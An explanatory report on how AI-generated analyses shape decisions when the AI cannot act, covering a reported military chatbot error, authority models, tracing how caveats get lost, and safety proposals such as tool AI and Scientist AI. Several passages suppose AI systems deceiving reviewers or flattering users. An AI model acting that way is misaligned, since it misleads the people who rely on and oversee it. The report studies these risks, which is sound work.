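# How AI-generated analyses influence organisational decisions when the AI cannot act

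## What it means for an AI to influence a decision it cannot make

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare material that people use to make decisions. A language model might summarise a case file, a statistical system might score a loan applicant, or a forecasting tool might estimate next quarter's demand. An employee with the authority to decide then reads the result. The AI cannot pay an invoice, reject an applicant or order stock, but it still affects what happens because people act on what they read.

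### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report by an analyst at a special operations command circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described the incident for CNN on 18 September. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells CNN's account, the analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government holdings, and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent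 it out.

Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and American aircraft were already in the air. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, other officials rechecked the original data shortly before the operation and found that it did not support the identification of the cargo. They called off the boarding.

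This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, where the manifest intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public. Outlets in several countries have repeated CNN's reporting without adding confirmation. Three senior Democratic senators wrote a letter asking inspectors general to investigate, but according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), nothing the senators released independently establishes the failures. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about what Washington and Beijing would have done next. The case is useful mainly because its steps are clear, but it doesn't show how often such things happen.

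The intelligence report was an *AI-generated analysis*: a report, summary, score, forecast, recommendation or explanation that an AI system produces wholly or partly and that someone uses in a decision. In this case, a person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the document, while AI supplied the conclusion and then the format. The format mattered because military decision-makers are used to treating this kind of document as a reliable source, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. Using AI a second time, for the format, added no information about the cargo, but it made a chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence, and any caveats in the original answer could easily have been lost along the way.

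The chatbot was an *advisory AI*, meaning a system that produces analyses but has neither the permission nor the technical means to act on them. It could draw on secret holdings but could not launch an aircraft. In this case, only people had *execution authority*, which is the permission and technical means to carry out an action, such as sending a payment, changing a record or boarding a ship. An AI with execution authority can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas an advisory AI can do damage only if a reader acts on its analysis.

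Whether an AI is advisory depends on how the organisation uses its output as much as on the software. A credit score is advice when a loan officer reads and weighs it. If the bank connects the same score to a rule that automatically rejects every applicant below 600, the combined system has execution authority over rejections, even though the scoring model is unchanged.

*Reliance* means acting on an analysis, while trust is an attitude towards it, and people can have either without the other. A clerk may doubt a system but follow it because the queue is long, and a doctor may think highly of a diagnostic tool but never open it. The commanders relied on the report when they began preparing to board, whatever they thought of it. United States federal record-keeping guidance also uses reliance as a test. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI usage and results as a record in cases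 that include relying on them in decision-making, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

*Over-reliance* is a narrower term that means following a wrong analysis when someone could have seen that it was wrong. The preparations for boarding probably qualify, since officials found the mistake once they looked. It is less clear who was at fault. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what checks anyone applied before the report reached the people planning the operation. The commanders who first read the report may not have had the underlying data at hand.

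### Beliefs, options and choices

An analysis can change what people believe, which options they consider, and which option they choose. In the ship case, all three changed. Officials came to believe that the cargo was nuclear. Boarding the vessel, which nobody had an evident reason to consider before, became an option, and they chose to prepare for it. After the later review, they dropped both the belief and the plan, so the final outcome (no boarding) was the same as if the analyst had never used the chatbot. An auditor who compared only final outcomes would find no effect, and would miss the aircraft, the boarding teams and the risk of an accident while they were deployed.

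The three kinds of change often occur separately, and each leaves different traces. Suppose an AI picks ten CVs out of 300 for a recruiter, who judges all ten accurately and hires the best candidate among them. Checking the ten again would not reveal the AI's influence, because she has no false beliefs about those candidates. The AI influenced her choice by excluding the other 290, and she would have to look at some of those CVs to detect the effect.

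An AI's analysis can also change a choice without changing anyone's beliefs. A manager who thinks two suppliers are equally good may choose the one at the top of the AI's list. An official may privately disagree with a risk score but follow it because she would have to explain herself, in writing, only if she departed from it.

A forecast may influence a decision by changing what the decision-maker expects to happen. In a letter described by FedScoop, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited public reports that President Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Whether the answer to such a question changed the decision is much harder to find out than whether it changed expectations, since a president has other advisers and may have already made up his mind.

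An AI system can also give its users false beliefs without inventing anything. The senators' letter also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data during a US strike in Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, the system may have processed its inputs correctly and still misinformed its users about what was there.

None of these effects is bad in itself, since organisations commission analyses to influence their decisions. If the ship really had been carrying weapons components, the same events would have given commanders a true belief and an option they needed, possibly sooner than an unaided analyst could have.

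### Formal and real authority

The chatbot had no right to decide about the ship, but aircraft took off in response to its conclusion. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) offers an economic account of how this can happen. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Different people can hold the two, and in their model information determines who has real authority.

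The model has a superior and a subordinate who face several possible projects. The projects look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be disastrous for both people, so an uninformed person prefers doing nothing to picking blind. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. She has the right to refuse, but refusing gets her nothing, while approving benefits her on average as long as their interests overlap. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e, despite having no formal authority.

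A superior with a good adviser, human or AI, rationally investigates less herself, even if she is not lazy and feels no psychological pull towards machines. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how far their interests agree. If e is the probability that the subordinate is informed, the superior's return on a little more effort to inform herself is (1 − αe)B. This return falls as the subordinate becomes better informed or better aligned with her.

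Suppose a manager has two hours a day to sign or refuse 40 AI-written recommendations on customers' refund claims. Checking one properly means opening the records and redoing the reasoning, which takes 20 minutes. She can therefore check six and must decide the other 34 more or less unread. In the model's terms, E is 6/40, or 0.15. The AI makes a recommendation in every case, so if she signs them all, her signature is on all 40 decisions but the AI has effectively made 34 of them.

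Whether signing recommendations unread is negligent depends on the error rate and the money at stake. Suppose that signing a correct recommendation is worth £100 to the firm, signing a wrong one costs £1,000, and refusing is worth nothing. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, an unread signature is worth 0.95 × £100 − 0.05 × £1,000, or £45 on average. A manager who refused everything she had not checked would give up 34 × £45 = £1,530 a day. If 15% are wrong, the same signature loses £65 on average and she should refuse all 34. If a correct approval gains G and a wrong one loses L, signing unread makes money on average only when the error rate is below G/(G + L), which is about 9% with these figures.

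She cannot tell from the documents whether the error rate is 5% or 15%, because the 40 recommendations are competently written either way. If she picks her six checks at random and always spots an error when she checks, she will find about one error every three days at 5% and nearly one a day at 15%, so she learns something about the rate, though slowly.

For an armed boarding of a Chinese vessel, L is enormous, so the tolerable error rate is close to zero. Approving the boarding without checking the analysis therefore looks indefensible, except that the commanders did not know it came from a chatbot. The report had the same format as any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they presumably assigned it the error rate of ordinary intelligence, which experience had taught them to act on. When other officials opened the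 underlying data, real authority returned to the people with formal authority, though nobody's decision rights had changed.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and their model only partly fits an advisory AI. Their subordinate keeps quiet when he knows nothing, because a blind pick could hurt him too, so a proposal is evidence that somebody has done the work. A chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, because chatbots commonly produce one whether or not the material supports it. Their subordinate also has a favourite project, and much of the economics concerns what the superior loses when he steers towards it. But control can also pass to an AI that has no favourite. Nothing public suggests that any person or system favoured boarding the ship, and a plain mistake about the cargo was enough.

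Aghion and Tirole's list of conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority does carry over, and it includes overload and urgency. The manager with 40 recommendations is overloaded. A wartime command is short of time, and the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 aims, among other things, for faster battlefield decisions. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," said one of CNN's sources, whom Hindustan Times also quotes. Presumably AI speeds up good ideas too. Aghion and Tirole did not treat a subordinate's real authority as a defect, since a subordinate who expects approval has more reason to look for good projects. An AI may not need that encouragement, but the manager gets a comparable benefit because she keeps the £1,530 a day she would otherwise give up, provided the error rate is as low as she thinks.

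### How widely organisations use AI analysis

The analyses vary widely. Banks and insurers have used credit and fraud scores for decades, and retailers use demand forecasts. Language models have added written work, including summaries of long files, research memos, bid comparisons and draft recommendations with reasons attached. Ynetnews lists US military uses ranging from intelligence analysis and target selection to budgeting, logistics and supply chains.

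Around the start of 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that the department says lets personnel conduct deep research, format documents and analyse video or imagery, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The department later said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used it within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. That is more than two in five of the roughly three million military and civilian staff the department's AI strategy aims to reach.

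The department's figure is a count of users in one very large organisation and should not be generalised to companies or other governments. A sergeant who tidies up a memo counts the same as an analyst who asks what a ship is carrying, and the figure does not show how many of the answers went into a decision. According to Hindustan Times, intelligence experts told CNN that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

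## What removing the power to act prevents and what it leaves

An organisation that has doubts about an AI system can deny the system the power to act. This gives the organisation very good protection against some failures and almost none against others.

### One error in two systems

Suppose a company uses AI to handle its suppliers' invoices and receives a forged letter saying that a long-standing supplier has moved to a new bank account. The AI treats the letter as genuine. If the AI is advisory, it writes a memo recommending that the company pay an outstanding £80,000 into the new account, and the finance manager reads the memo and sends the money. If the AI has execution authority, it sends the money itself, and the thief gets the same £80,000.

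When the AI can only advise, a person performs the harmful act, and she may know things that the software doesn't. Perhaps she spoke to the supplier yesterday and heard nothing about a new bank. She can also refuse because something feels wrong, even if her objection fits no rule that a programmer thought of in advance. But her involvement helps only if she has the relevant knowledge or looks for it, and a well-written memo gives her little reason to look.

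The manager is also slower than a system that can act. If 200 forged letters arrived overnight, the system could pay all 200 before the office opened, but she might not get to her first memo until Thursday. The delay gives people time to check, as it did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. If nobody checks, the company loses the same money a few days later.

Whether anyone can reverse the harm depends mainly on the act. A bank can sometimes recall a recent payment, whoever sent it, but nobody can undo an armed boarding. The cleanup, however, differs between systems that execute and systems that advise. The company can use an executing system's log to list the payments it needs to chase. An advisory system's mistake may also have spread to the supplier file, a quarterly report and several people's understanding, and the company has to correct each separately.

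If an AI can act, a fault in it can repeat in every similar case until someone switches it off. An error in an AI-written memo spreads only as people read and reuse the memo, usually more slowly, and any reader may catch it. But the error can reach departments whose computers have no connection to the AI, and switching off the AI doesn't withdraw the memo. If many organisations use the same model, they may all receive the same wrong advice at about the same time.

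After the executing system's mistake, investigators would probably ask who connected it to the bank and what limits they set. They would find the finance manager's name on the payment after the advisory system's mistake. She might say that she relied on the memo, and the software vendor might say that its product only gave advice. The law has its own rules for dividing responsibility, but the company is tempted to stop investigating at the first person it can name, which leaves the faulty system in use.

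### Authorised payments on false grounds

Access controls are the part of a computer system that permits or blocks an operation. When the finance manager sends the £80,000, the payment software checks her identity, whether her job includes making payments, whether the amount is within her limit and perhaps whether a second person has approved it. These checks cover only her and her request, so the software follows its rules correctly by allowing the payment, whether or not the supplier really changed banks.

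If the AI had tried to send the money from its own account on the system, the same software would have blocked the payment, even if it was sound, because the AI has no right to make payments. Access controls check whether a user is permitted to take an action, whatever the reason for it. They therefore stop an unauthorised action even when nobody understands why the AI attempted it, but they cannot help when an authorised person acts on a false belief. A second approver adds little protection if they read only the same memo.

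A company can set up checks that detect some false grounds for a decision. For example, it might require an employee to confirm any change of bank details by ringing the supplier on a number already on file, and set the payment software to refuse a new account until someone has recorded the call. The software still cannot determine whether the letter requesting the change is genuine, but the call gives the company a second source. This is practical for bank details because the company knows in advance that they matter and whom to ask. A claim such as "this market will grow by 8% a year" is much harder to check because there is no record of future growth to consult.

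Logs have a similar gap, which makes an advisory AI harder to audit in this respect than one that acts. An investigator who searches for everything the advisory AI did will find that it read a letter and wrote a memo, both of which it was allowed to do. The payment appears under the manager's name, and nothing in the log connects it to the memo unless somebody attached the memo. If an AI had made the payment itself, the payment would appear under the AI's own account, along with every other payment it had made.

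### A worked example

Few organisations have the numbers needed to tell whether an AI does less harm when it can only advise or when it can act, so all the figures here are invented. In this example, an AI that can only advise produces 1,000 analyses a year, of which 30 (3%) are materially wrong. People adopt 21 (70%) of the wrong analyses and catch half of those before acting, so the other 10.5 become harmful decisions. An AI that can act and makes the same 30 errors produces 30 harmful decisions if it has no safeguards, or 3 if technical checks block 90% of the errors.

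| Arrangement | Harmful decisions a year | Assumption that drives the result | If that assumption is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory AI | 30 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 10.5 | People catch half of the wrong analyses they adopt | 18.9 if they catch a tenth |
| Executing AI, no safeguard | 30 | 3% of analyses are wrong | 60 if 6% are wrong |
| Executing AI, checks block 90% | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | The checks block 90% of errors | 10.5 if they block 65% |

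The error rate multiplies all three results equally, so it affects the amount of harm but cannot change the order. The advisory AI does better than the unprotected executing AI only because people don't adopt some of its wrong analyses and catch some of those they do adopt. If they adopted every wrong analysis and caught none, the advisory AI would also produce 30 harmful decisions. If people adopt a share *a* of wrong analyses and catch a share *c* of those, and technical checks block a share *b* of the executing AI's errors, the advisory AI is safer when *a*(1 − *c*) is smaller than 1 − *b*. With these figures the left side is 0.35, so the executing AI becomes safer once its checks block more than 65% of errors.

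A 90% block rate is hard to achieve, however. Suppose 10 of the 30 errors break a rule that software can test, such as paying the same invoice twice, and the other 20 are permitted actions based on false information. Checks that stop 90% of the first group and none of the second leave 1 + 20 = 21 harmful decisions, twice the advisory figure. Anyone who quotes a high block rate should therefore say which errors it covers.

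The company could also use both safeguards by running the technical checks on the AI's recommendations before people read them. If the checks block 90% of errors and people treat the remaining three a year like any others, adopting 35% of them, the result is 3 × 0.35, or about one harmful decision a year. The actual figure would probably be somewhat higher, because errors that pass automatic checks are likely to be more plausible and readers may read less carefully when they know the checks exist. Even if people adopted all three errors, the result would be no worse than with the executing system under the same checks.

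Counting only harmful decisions overlooks the good advice that human reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers adopt 85% of the 970 correct analyses, each correct analysis acted on is worth £100, and each harmful decision costs £1,000. The advisory arrangement then earns 824.5 × £100 − 10.5 × £1,000, or £71,950 a year, against £67,000 for the executing system with no safeguard. If each analysis takes ten minutes to read and the reader's time costs £30 an hour, reading all 1,000 costs £5,000, which wipes out the difference. If a harmful decision costs £10,000 instead, the advisory arrangement loses £22,550 before reading costs and the executing system loses £203,000. Human review is then well worth paying for, but the company would do better still without the AI, since both arrangements lose money.

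The discussion so far has treated the errors as accidents. If an AI's errors served a goal, they would tend to be ones that people adopt without noticing, and human review would be much less useful than it appears from these figures. There is a much older debate about whether an AI that only gives answers could have such a goal.

### Tool AI and question-answering AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His argument, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

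Karnofsky described agent AI and tool AI as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and probably in far more capable systems too. A tool in this sense has no overall aim, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, but he accepted that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

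The forum post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the distinction with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. Its two plans are to kill all humans, or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would only list both, and the person reading the list would reject the first at once. This advantage depends on the reader being able to see that an option is bad. The finance manager's memo recommends paying a supplier that the company does owe, so it gives the reader no obvious reason to reject it.

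Karnofsky was arguing partly against *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The paper examines an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky objected that the paper assumes that such a system has a drive of its own that people must confine, whereas a tool would have no such drive.

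They were therefore disagreeing less about the value of withholding actions than about whether a very capable question-answering system would have goals. Without goals, the remaining dangers are mistakes and misuse. A system with goals could also pursue them through its answers, because people act on what it tells them. Karnofsky quoted an earlier argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, for instance to choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky called this vague and pointed out that ordinary software searches through options without having goals.

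His case is weaker on the second step, summarising the calculation for the user. To reduce a long calculation to a readable page, the program needs some criterion for what to include. If its developers reward summaries that users like, the program may come to tell users what they like to hear. If they reward summaries that lead to good results, it may earn the most reward by leaving out a true but discouraging fact. Both problems can arise without a hidden motive. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a question-answering AI might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, and that people can misuse even a safe one.

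Some readers who replied to Karnofsky's text made the more practical objection that people will turn tools into agents whatever the risks, because agents are faster and save labour. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of this, in which rival developers build agents to gain power quickly. He answered that the proper response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That may be right, but the safety of a tool then depends on its owners continuing to use it as one, and the payments company could connect its advisory AI to the bank when staff are busy.

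### Scientist AI

Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed with alarm that the leading companies were concentrating on agents. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing any outcome in it.

They describe agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, *affordances* are the actions open to a system, and *goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. A company that withholds execution authority from a chatbot reduces only its affordances. The chatbot usually keeps some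 goal-directedness in their sense, because developers commonly train such models further on instructions and on people's ratings of their answers.

The Scientist AI would also lack goals. One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and exponentially less to those with longer descriptions. A second component, the inference machine, estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is right by taking a weighted average across all the theories. Suppose two theories are equally well supported, and one implies an 80% chance that a payment is fraudulent while the other implies 0%. The system should report 40%. A conventionally trained model might settle on one theory and report 80% or 0%, without indicating that the other existed.

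The design also separates the claim that someone wrote a statement from the claim that the statement is true. The AI in the example read in the forged letter that the supplier had changed banks and took it as fact. A Scientist AI would consider different explanations for the letter, including a real change of bank and fraud. If it worked, the manager would see a probability that the supplier had changed banks, which no access control could give her.

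Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI of this kind would still affect the world, because its users act on what it tells them. They are particularly concerned about predictions that influence their own accuracy. Suppose an AI forecasts that a supplier will go bankrupt. The supplier's customers read the forecast and cancel their orders, and it goes bankrupt. If the AI had forecast survival, the customers might have stayed and the supplier might have survived. Either forecast could have been accurate, so training an AI for accuracy doesn't determine which one it gives, even though the choice could decide whether the supplier survives.

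One proposed remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on events. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but a customer deciding whether to cancel an order has to act in the actual world, where other customers may have read the same forecast. The more people use the system, the more the actual world may differ from the hypothetical one.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also criticises the proposal, arguing that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful version would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues themselves noted in 2025 that researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular domains and had not yet shown that they could scale. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics also worry a Scientist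 AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

Bengio's group has since argued formally, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), that an AI trained to approximate the right probabilities can predict agents and their actions honestly without becoming an agent itself. The argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but it doesn't rule out people using the predictor as part of a system that acts. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In *AI Safety* (2026), a Scientist AI supervises another system by forecasting the consequences of that system's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch, while independent verification and operational controls provide the other safeguards.

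For a company, a successful Scientist AI would mainly lower the error rate and make doubt more visible. It would not stop a manager from asking the wrong question or reading a 40% probability as "probably fine".

### Losing control without an unauthorised act

The risks discussed so far involve one AI and the people who read its output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk to whole societies that does not depend on any AI having bad goals or exceeding its permissions. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, paid and reasonably content. If AI does most of that work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Each organisation that replaces people may be making a sensible choice for itself,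 while people as a group lose influence over economies and states.

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make the decisions but increasingly look to AI for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is, so real authority moves to the AI advising them. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) list epistemic power, which concerns knowledge, separately from authoritative and physical power. An AI without authoritative or physical power may still have a great deal of epistemic power.

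Ministers have always depended on civil servants to tell them what the law is. Civil servants are also citizens, who have to live under the laws they draft and can object or resign. Kulveit and colleagues think this human involvement has done more to keep governments tied to people's interests than people notice, because no government has operated without it.

They also describe how the change could become hard to reverse. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. And when people expect AI to take over a task, employers and workers have less reason to invest in the skill. A finance department might stop training staff to examine invoices and save money for several years, until few people are left who would notice a bad memo. In the worked example, the share of adopted errors that people catch would fall from half towards a tenth, and harmful decisions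 would rise from 10.5 to nearly 19 a year, although nobody had given the AI new permissions. The company might then buy a second AI to check the first, but it would still need someone able to judge the second.

Gradual loss of control involves no particular action that access controls could block or logs could flag. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintentional, with no single responsible agent or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That would be difficult when AI only advises, because a person signs every decision. Kulveit and colleagues also consider rules that require human oversight, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs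 them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory treats society as too passive. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict, organised resistance and people changing their minds about AI. He expects the process to branch and sometimes reverse. The aftermath of the Chinese ship incident gives this a little support, since three senators asked for an investigation within the same year, though that is much less than a change in how an army uses chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they answer that companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence the politics and culture that resistance would depend on. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable,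 though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a narrower point that is easier to apply to an organisation. Handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment requires that a transfer of authority erodes people's real influence and that they then lose any realistic means of regaining it. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and Kulveit and colleagues offer mostly arguments about incentives. The company could collect such evidence for its finance department fairly easily, by switching off the AI for a week and seeing whether staff can still tell which invoices to pay.

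## Tracing an AI analysis from first draft to decision

An access log can show that a finance manager sent £80,000 to a thief, but not which memo persuaded her to do it. To find the memo, someone has to start with her signature and work back through the documents that led to it. Tracing the documents is also worthwhile before a large decision, while the drafts still exist and their authors remember what they left out.

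### Working backwards from the signature

1. Write down what the decision-maker approved, in the words of the official record, and when she approved it.
2. List everything she saw before then, including attachments, dashboards, emails and chatbot answers. Mark the items she actually opened.
3. For each item, name the person, company or AI system that produced it. For an AI system, note the version and the instruction someone gave it.
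4. Find the material that each item drew on and ask the same questions about that. Stop at material that doesn't come from another document, such as a bank record, an interview or somebody's guess.
5. Compare each document with the ones it drew on. Note what disappeared, what changed and what is new.

Tracing every sentence behind a big decision could take weeks, so it makes sense to trace only the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For a proposal to close a depot, that means tracing the expected saving but not the history of the building.

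Two documents that agree may both come from the same spreadsheet. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, warns that several AI outputs can seem to confirm one another while repeating a shared premise. Tracing each document back to its sources exposes this, because both lead to the same place. Hill also suggests asking the people who authorised a decision what they thought it rested on, then comparing their answers with the documents. It is best to ask before they see the results of the trace.

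Working backwards from a decision leads only to material that survived. If an AI left 290 CVs off a recruiter's shortlist, they appear nowhere in her papers. Whoever does the trace therefore has to ask for the full set of inputs to each selection, whether a person or a system made it.

### Where AI enters the chain

When AI sorts cases into urgent and routine, senior staff may never see the routine ones. When it proposes options, missing ones are hard to notice because a list of three sensible options looks complete. A score doesn't show what went into it. A supplier's risk score of 72 may rest on two-year-old accounts, so a trace needs to include the inputs, their dates and the cut-off someone chose.

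An AI that summarises evidence or drafts a paper can keep every fact and still leave out the doubts. Meeting notes are a particular problem because they often serve as the official record of one decision and as material for the next. Suppose a director says she would agree once the company has heard from its biggest customer, and the AI notetaker writes "The board agreed". Anyone who later traces the decision will start from a false account of it. A client who receives a contractor's report may see only the finished document, and has to ask for the rest of the chain.

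Cristofaro, Bañón-Gomis and Giardino (2026) collected written accounts for *The invisible hand of generative AI* from 120 managers at small and medium-sized Italian firms that regularly used generative AI in decisions. They conclude that AI helped bring together scattered evidence and past lessons, at stages from defining the problem to recording what the firm had learned. But they also describe claims becoming separated from their evidence, and caveats, dissent and alternatives becoming harder to see. The study used one manager's questionnaire per firm, and the researchers found some of the managers through their own contacts. It gives good reasons to look for these problems but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

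### How doubts disappear

Long before AI, people in organisations drew conclusions from evidence and passed them on without it. James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). A credit analyst might read 60 pages of accounts and tell a lender only that the borrower is "sound". The lender can't check the judgement from that one word, so she has to decide how far to trust the analyst. March and Simon saw that this gives influence to whoever draws the conclusion, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole later called real authority.

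Every large organisation needs uncertainty absorption because its leaders can't read everything. An AI summary does the same job as the analyst's, but the lender can ask the analyst what worried him about the accounts. If she asks a chatbot, it generates a new answer, which may not describe what shaped the original summary.

Hill's theory, from September 2026, concerns a more specific loss, which he calls "qualification attrition" and this report calls *qualification loss*. Assumptions, uncertainty or dissent disappear as people and AI systems summarise an analysis and pass it on. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. Later summaries reduce this to "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Each summary may have been reasonable, but the executive who signs no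 longer has what she needs to judge the option. Hill calls this shortfall the "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that matter to a decision and those that the person authorising it can find, understand and challenge.

A short document can keep its qualifications. "60% chance of saving £2 million, 40% chance of losing £1 million" fits on one line. It leaves out all the evidence, so it absorbs uncertainty in March and Simon's sense, but a reader can still see the risk. A 200-page report with every table attached may still have an unconditional recommendation on its first page.

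Hill hasn't tested his theory empirically. He thinks AI may make the loss worse by producing more intermediate documents that look complete, and producing them faster, but he hasn't shown that it causes more loss than ordinary office summarising. He says his theory only combines existing ideas if the gap doesn't help predict which decisions rest on weak grounds, after researchers account for the quality of the analysis and of people's reliance on it. Researchers could start testing the theory by comparing successive drafts of the same recommendation in organisations with and without AI.

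Hill names a close rival, the 2026 working paper *Generative AI as an epistemic technology* by McCarthy, Hannigan and Baum. He says it describes how AI-generated claims move through an organisation and gain authority before anyone has settled whether they are sound. A claim can gain authority this way even if its wording stays the same, for instance when someone copies it from a chat window into a board paper. The false report about the Chinese ship probably gained authority from its standard military format. Comparing drafts would reveal the loss that Hill describes, but it could miss a gain in authority. Finding that gain requires looking at how readers treated the same claim at each stage and whether anyone checked it in between.

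### The depot that "saves £2.0 million"

Suppose an analyst uses an AI system to study whether a company should close a depot. They find that closing it saves £2.0 million if delivery volumes hold, which has a probability of 0.6, and otherwise loses £1.0 million. The expected gain is 0.6 × £2.0 million − 0.4 × £1.0 million, or £0.8 million. The board then approves the closure on the strength of a paper that mentions only a £2.0 million saving. Working backwards from the board's approval gives this trace:

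| Document | Producer | Drew on | Wording | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper | Operations director | Briefing | "Approve closure (saves £2.0 million)" | Nothing more |
| Briefing | AI drafting tool | Manager's summary | "Closing the depot saves £2.0 million" | The condition that volumes hold |
| Summary | Regional manager | Analysis | "Should save £2.0 million if volumes hold" | The 0.6 and the possible £1.0 million loss |
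| Analysis | Analyst with an AI system | Cost records and a sales manager's estimate | Both outcomes, with probabilities | How the sales manager arrived at 0.6 |

The largest loss happened in the regional manager's summary, which he wrote without AI. A company that checked only the AI's work would have missed it. The 0.6 also traces back to a guess by the sales manager.

Whether the missing qualification matters depends on the alternatives to closing the depot. If the only alternative is to leave it as it is, with no gain or loss, closing it is right on either figure. If volumes hold with probability *p*, the expected gain in millions is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. The true probability could therefore be well below the sales manager's 0.6 without changing the decision.

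But suppose the landlord offers a rent cut worth a guaranteed £1.2 million if the company stays. A board that believes closure saves £2.0 million will turn the offer down, giving up £1.2 million for a closure worth £0.8 million on average. Closing would be better than the rent cut only if *p* were above about 0.73. The missing qualification reverses the choice whenever the company has a guaranteed alternative worth between £0.8 million and £2.0 million.

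It also hides the value of waiting, because a board that thinks the saving is certain has no reason to consider waiting. Suppose there is no rent offer, but the depot's biggest customer will decide next month whether to renew its contract, and that decision will settle whether volumes hold. If the company waited and closed the depot only if the customer renewed, its expected gain would be 0.6 × £2.0 million, or £1.2 million. That is £0.4 million more than it gets by closing now, less the cost of a month's delay.

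### Choosing, rethinking and justifying

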